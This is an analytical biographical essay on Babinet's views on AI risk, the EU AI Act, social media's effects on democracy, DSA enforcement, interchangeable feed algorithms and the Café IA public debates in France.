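Babinet's views on existential risk from AI, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, are poorly documented. He came closest to the subject at the Paris hearing in March 2024, where he described a debate between experts who wanted a moratorium on AI, naming Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and others who called the idea absurd and wanted to continue for the benefits. He found it difficult to take a side. He said he was "rather optimistic", but that the question was one of epistemology, meaning what anyone can know. Until the answer became clearer, he wanted a measured approach that would begin to introduce regulation and help as many people as possible understand AI.

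Babinet did not say how likely he thought extinction or loss of control was, and "rather optimistic" could cover many estimates. He also simplified the debate a little. Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Hinton had not. It is unclear how Babinet reacted to the letter when it appeared.

At the same hearing, Babinet described the fears he had met at village debates in the Drôme and the Vaucluse as very largely fantasies. The villagers had told him they were afraid for their jobs, their autonomy and the environment, and of an Orwellian state. His remark was about these fears and was not a judgment on Bengio and Hinton.

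Admitting uncertainty is reasonable on a question that divides the leading researchers. The coin image is less helpful, because it suggests that people can wait for the result and then respond. If the pessimists are right, it might be too late to respond by then. Babinet partly allowed for this by calling for regulation before anyone knew the answer, so it matters what kind of regulation he had in mind.

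### The AI Act

One week before the Paris hearing, the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's majority, praised it as the best balance between regulation and innovation. She preferred its levels of risk to separate rules for each sector, which she thought would have become hopelessly complicated as new uses appeared. Babinet said he was "fairly reserved" about the law. He objected in particular to its classification by number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, which he called "fairly absurd".

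He was probably thinking of the rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, although its threshold is the amount of computation used in training. The law treats a model as posing a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. Tokens count indirectly, because the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

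Computation is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. A model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that crossed it two years ago. But developers know the figure before they release a model, the figure is hard to dispute, and the threshold spares small companies, which cannot afford so much computing. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it judges equally capable. "Absurd" therefore seems too harsh, and Babinet did not suggest a better test. His objection also fits poorly with his answer on the moratorium, because this part of the law deals most directly with the dangers Bengio and Hinton had warned about.

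In June 2025 he made a different complaint, telling the Assemblée nationale that Europe had useful laws against online manipulation but was failing to apply them fully, partly for fear of a confrontation with the United States. He counted the AI Act among these laws "to a certain extent", but the criticism was hardly fair to that act. Its bans on a few practices had applied only since February, its duties for general-purpose models would start in August, and those for high-risk systems were not due until 2026 and 2027.

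An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act will require much of what Babinet and Lenoir wanted for recruitment software in 2020, but companies that sell such software now have sixteen more months to comply.

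## Social networks, democracy and the Café IA debates, from 2024

On 4 June 2025 Babinet opened his evidence to the foreign affairs committee by admitting that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. In the Assemblée nationale minutes he traces this belief to the 1990s, when the Berlin Wall had fallen and writers such as Francis Fukuyama and Thomas Friedman expected the world to become democratic. He thought events around 2010 had begun to reverse this view. His own view must have changed later, because in about 2016 he still wanted to build consensus through online consultations.

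The hopes were older. In *Comment les hippies, Dieu et la science ont inventé internet* ("How hippies, God and science invented the internet"), Babinet (2023) portrayed little-known inventors who helped create the internet over more than seventy years. The ideals his title alludes to are easy to find in that history. Stewart Brand, who published a catalogue of tools for American communes, promoted computers as a means of personal freedom. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, declared in 1996 that anyone would be able to express any belief online without fear. Other enthusiasts borrowed the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's idea of a layer of thought joining all human minds.

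Much of this came true, since almost anyone can now publish. But when so many people publish, somebody has to decide what others see. *Que peut l’éducation au numérique* (Derrac, 2026) quotes the American programmer Aaron Swartz, who observed in 2007 that everyone now had a right to speak and the question was who would be heard.

Babinet still values social networks as an alternative source of news when a few owners control much of the press. The protests of October 2026 showed why people disagree about this. Emmanuel Macron said in Marseille that social networks were damaging French democracy (Hessoun, 2026, *Pour Macron, les réseaux sociaux abîment la démocratie française*). A few days earlier, Barel (2026) had argued in *Réseaux sociaux* that the networks let young protesters tell their own story while most of the media played down police violence.

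### Advertising, anger and foreign interference

Babinet blames the platforms' business model. They sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, and their algorithms favour posts that hold attention. Insults often hold it better than arguments do, because people who agree share them, people who object reply, and the algorithm may count both as interest. *Reseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), from the French human rights league (LDH), gives much the same explanation.

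He told the deputies that Stanford studies had shown that social networks amplify a hateful remark six to eight times more than a reasoned one. He did not name the studies, and the figure does not match the best-known research. He may have been thinking of a 2018 MIT study, but it compared how fast true and false stories spread on Twitter and did not look at hatred. It found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

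Recent research finds a smaller effect. In 2025 Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% of those in chronological order, an increase of about a fifth. The study measured shares of a feed rather than the reach of a single post, but its result does not support a factor of six.

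The deputy Laurent Mazaury wondered whether the real cause was human nature. He had once worked on a good-news television programme that did not last. In Milli's study, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked for them. This partly answers his objection, since people may stop to look at quarrels without wanting to see more of them.

Babinet gave an example from his own week. Two days earlier he had told the parliamentary inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors, by his own account, that democracy "is not soluble in social networks as they are", a French way of saying that the two do not mix. He said trolls took the sentence out of context and thousands of hostile comments called him an enemy of democracy. The Assemblée nationale's minutes of the inquiry have a milder version, in which social networks in their current form are incompatible with a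 healthy democracy. Even that could sound like a call for censorship when it came from a government adviser, so some of the critics may have understood him and disagreed.

Babinet argued that foreign states exploit the same weakness. He cited the "Gerasimov doctrine", named after the head of the Russian general staff, and dated it to the 2000s. Gerasimov published the article behind the name in 2013, and Mark Galeotti, the scholar who coined the phrase, has since said that no such doctrine exists. Foreign interference is real, however. Another deputy, Michel Herbillon, reminded the committee that Romania had annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after a campaign that used thousands of automated accounts. Babinet saw this automation as a second generation of disinformation, which could overwhelm democracies if they did not prepare.

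The effect of such campaigns on people's opinions is less certain. Vincent Champain, whose think tank had written the report under discussion, said that their effect was hard to measure and that they worked mainly where a society was already unstable. Research on Russian accounts in the 2016 American election found that 1% of Twitter users received 70% of the exposure to them, and detected no effect on opinions or votes. AI makes it much cheaper to write a different message for each reader, so these results may understate the danger now.

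Babinet wanted France to arm itself "literally", with more money for Viginum, the state service that detects foreign interference online, and with operations of its own. He said that Russian trolls had spread disinformation in Mali without an equivalent response from the French army. But there had been some response from fake accounts that Facebook linked to people associated with the French military. These accounts had argued with fake Russian ones in the Central African Republic and Mali, and Facebook removed them in December 2020. Such operations are risky for a democracy because, once exposed, they make its true statements harder to believe too.

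### Enforcing the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for public debate, elections and children. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Babinet attributed the Commission's hesitation to enforce the law to the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, who kept accusing Europe of censorship.

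Six months later the Commission issued its first DSA fine, 120 million euros against X, formerly Twitter. The fine was partly for selling blue ticks that wrongly suggested X had verified account holders' identities, and partly for denying data to researchers, which Babinet had criticised at the TikTok inquiry. Within weeks the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the law, from entering the country, confirming the confrontation Babinet had described. In February 2026 the Commission also provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law.

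Whether such fines deter anyone depends on the company. X's revenue was probably a little under 3 billion dollars a year, so the fine took around 5% of that, which is close to the maximum if the Commission counts only X's revenue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had revenue of about 165 billion dollars in 2024. Its maximum fine would have been almost 10 billion, or about a sixth of its profit. That would hurt, but Meta might still rather pay it once than give up a profitable way of ranking posts.

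Babinet argued that fines are too low, citing as evidence that a technology giant's share price rises on the day it is fined. Facebook's shares did rise in July 2019, when news of a 5-billion-dollar American penalty came out. But shares can rise after even a very large fine if investors had feared a larger one or a ban on part of the business, so the rise alone does not show that the fine was too small.

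He also wanted courts to raise the fine when a company appeals and loses, so that it would no longer be worth paying lawyers to delay. The EU's Court of Justice can already increase a DSA fine. Raising it after every failed appeal would punish companies for defending themselves, including those with a reasonable case.

His argument about deceptive design, or "dark patterns", is stronger. These are screens that steer people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. His example was the cookie banner (the request to let a website track its visitors), on which accepting takes one click and refusing takes several. He thought a legislator who understood code would have required a browser setting that let people answer once for all sites. France has shown that penalties can change such designs. In January 2022 its data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of 150 million euros for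 Google and 60 million for Facebook over this practice, and Google soon added a button to refuse everything.

The DSA already bans many deceptive interfaces, but fines don't compensate the people harmed. Champain pointed out that if 100,000 people each suffer a small wrong online, the courts would need 100,000 complaints to remedy it. *Conception des services numériques et droits humains* (2026), an opinion from the national human rights commission (CNCDH), proposes a new form of liability for how companies design their services. This would go further than Babinet's fines if it let users claim compensation.

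Sophia Chikirou, of La France insoumise, suggested going further and making platforms apply for a licence, as broadcasters do. Babinet replied that European law already imposed conditions on them and that overly strict conditions could lead to censorship. By the autumn of 2026, the French Senate had passed a bill that would let the administration order social networks to remove certain content within 24 hours. *Blocage des réseaux sociaux* (Kloetzli, 2026) attacked the bill as a drift towards a security state.

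### Letting users choose the algorithm

Babinet's most original proposal, which he calls interchangeable algorithms, is a law requiring social networks to let users replace the ranking system with one of their choice. He complained that Twitter showed him only far-right posts although he did not share those views, and that the company answered questions about this by pointing to code it had published four years earlier. Twitter had actually published the code two years earlier, but he was right that it explained little, since the ranking also depends on data that Twitter had not released. Michel Guiniot, a Rassemblement national deputy, told him to keep his political opinions to himself.

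Research on X supports the complaint. In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave American users either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who switched to it moved towards conservative positions on several questions.

Bluesky, a smaller network, already works much as Babinet would like. Suppose a user follows two people who write about the national budget. One insults the finance minister and gets 100 likes and 300 replies, most of them angry. The other posts a chart of where the money goes and gets 150 likes and 20 replies. A feed that ranks posts by likes plus replies puts the insult first, by 400 to 170. If the user switches to a feed that ranks by likes alone, the chart comes first, by 150 to 100.

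Anyone with some programming skill can offer such a feed. When the user opens it, Bluesky requests an ordered list of posts from the creator's server, then fetches and displays them. The user keeps the same account and contacts. Mastodon, Babinet's other example, fits less well because its main feed is chronological.

A Stanford-led experiment published in 2025 showed that outside ranking can work on X too, without the company's help. About 1,250 people installed a browser extension that moved posts hostile to the opposing party, or to democracy, further down the page. After ten days, their feelings towards that party had warmed by about two points on a scale of 100, a small but quick change.

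However, most people never change a default setting, and some would choose an angrier feed. In the 2023 experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects, partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had begun to follow. Privacy is another difficulty, because many Facebook posts, unlike Bluesky's, are for friends only. The firm Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an outside app.

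The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users, but the platforms design that feed themselves. The TikTok inquiry's report of September 2025, summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory, goes further. It recommends an EU duty of "algorithmic pluralism", modelled on the rules that protect a variety of media. This is close to Babinet's idea. Meanwhile, *Présidentielle 2027* (Loupia, 2026) describes French internet users who say they have blocked far-right accounts by the million before the presidential election, without knowing how this affects the algorithms.

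Babinet said little about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that limits how the largest platforms use their market power. Jean Cattan, the secretary general of the CNNum, discussed it when he appeared with Babinet at the TikTok inquiry. Cattan wanted users to be able to move to another network without losing their data, as they keep their number when they change phone company. He also wanted networks to exchange messages with one another, which the DMA requires only of messaging services such as WhatsApp. Babinet's proposal for a new algorithm would help people who stay on a network, and Cattan's measures would complement it by helping those who want to leave.

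### Pseudonyms and the ban for under-15s

Babinet opposed any move to abolish the right to speak under a pseudonym, which he called almost constitutional. He supported a digital identity for public services, provided strong checks prevented abuse. The distinction makes sense, because a tax office needs to identify the people who write to it and a discussion forum usually does not. Pseudonyms let one person run a thousand accounts, but a network could check that each account belongs to a different person without publishing anyone's name.

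He also opposed banning social networks for children under 15, though he could accept a ban on screens up to the age of six. He told the inquiry that an age limit implied the networks were safe after that age, as if cigarettes were dangerous only before 15. Laure Miller, who was drafting the inquiry's report, replied that France bans tobacco for minors and also warns adults about it. The comparison therefore supports her position better than his. Children's complaints that their parents were always on their phones were better support for his view, because an age limit for children would not change how their parents behaved.

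Miller's view prevailed. eNCA's *French lawmakers urge social media ban for under-15s* reported that the inquiry called for the ban and for a 10 pm to 8 am curfew for those aged 15 to 18. On 21 July 2026 the two houses of Parliament agreed on a text that exempts no platform, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. To keep children out, a platform has to check adults' ages too, which could threaten the pseudonyms Babinet defends. An independent service could avoid this by confirming that someone is old enough without telling the platform who they are or learning which site they want to visit.

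### Café IA

Babinet doubted that schools could teach people to cope with the technology, because it changes faster than a national curriculum. He preferred to bring adults together. At the TikTok inquiry he cited the American political scientist Robert Putnam, who has studied how screen time reduces contact with people we did not choose to meet. Village cafés, churches and military service once provided such contact. However, much of the change came before social networks. By Babinet's own figures, daily screen time in the United States almost doubled between 1980 and 1988, when people were watching television.

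Café IA grew out of about a hundred local debates that the CNNum had organised by March 2024. Babinet held three of them while on holiday in the Drôme and the Vaucluse. At the Ville de Paris hearing he explained that "café" meant going where people already were. Local associations, perhaps of pensioners, teachers or computer enthusiasts, hosted the meetings. The CNNum offered a catalogue of programmes, helped adapt them to the audience and could bring in an expert from elsewhere. At the debates he described, the organisers explained how AI works and what it can do, and people talked about their hopes and fears. He wanted the hosts to carry on without the CNNum afterwards.

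Babinet gave the number of Café IA debates but not the number of participants. His evidence that the debates worked was that people thanked him and said they would see things differently. But people who give up an evening to discuss AI are probably more curious than most, and they may have thanked him out of politeness. A proper evaluation would test what participants understood before the meeting and again some months later, and compare them with people who had not attended.

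Scale is the larger problem. If thirty people came to each meeting, reaching 1% of the French population would take more than 22,000 meetings. Online courses can reach large numbers more easily. Babinet told the councillors that 4% of Finns had followed the free course Elements of AI, whereas Objectif IA, a French course he had helped to start at the Institut Montaigne, had reached about 0.5% of the French population. The French course still reached more people, some 340,000 against about 220,000. But the meetings are useful in a way these figures do not measure, because a villager worried about her job can get answers there that she could not get from a course.

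In February 2025 the Conseil national du numérique held a large public morning of debate to extend the Café IA programme. In the council's record of the event, *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the minister Clara Chappaz praises the cafés for letting people voice their doubts. Later that year the government turned the council into the CIANum and asked Babinet to extend Café IA nationwide. The CIANum's programme for 2025 to 2027, *Note d'intention*, includes work on digital inclusion and an online public consultation but does not mention Café IA.

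### A "Swiss army" of citizens

Babinet hoped that the people who came to these meetings would eventually form a "Swiss army", his reference to Switzerland's mostly part-time citizen soldiers. In Paris in 2024, he said he wanted it to govern the state's algorithms and perhaps design them. By June 2025 he also wanted it to decide what counted as foreign interference. He argued that if a government agency did this, people in France and abroad would accuse the state itself of interfering.

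The name is unfortunate, since the Swiss government commands the Swiss army and makes men serve in it. Babinet's real model was Taiwan, where the digital minister Audrey Tang had involved citizens in policy. Marek Kurek, from the council of European residents, objected in Paris that Taiwan was no example of democracy, and mentioned its biometric border checks. The objection was unfair, since Taiwan has free elections and regular changes of government. Taiwan offers a more precise example than the one Babinet gave. In 2024 Tang's ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 respondents to discuss fraudulent online advertising. Their proposals helped to shape a law that makes platforms responsible for such advertising.

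Babinet did not tell the deputies who would choose the French members. Party activists and even foreign agents could join if anyone could volunteer, and the public would have little more reason to trust members appointed by ministers than to trust a state agency. Drawing lots avoids both problems, and France has some experience of it. The Conseil national du numérique record includes Martine D., whom the Economic, Social and Environmental Council had chosen by lot for its work on AI. She found the subject daunting at first but learned a great deal from the hearings.

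She was helping to write advice, though. Identifying interference means working out who controls a group of accounts, often from technical traces and secret intelligence, and in the last days of a campaign this must be done within hours. Citizens drawn by lot could not do this alone, but they could act more like a jury, with Viginum presenting its evidence and the citizens deciding whether it was strong enough to publish. Some people would still reject their decision, especially if part of the evidence remained secret, but they could no longer say that the government had judged its own case.

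Such a body is better suited to checking the state's algorithms, because the work is less urgent and much more of the evidence can be public. For example, the family benefits agency gives claimants a risk score to decide whom to inspect. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two old versions of the scoring algorithm and found that a low income raised the score. A citizen panel with access to the current code could ask whether it treats people fairly.
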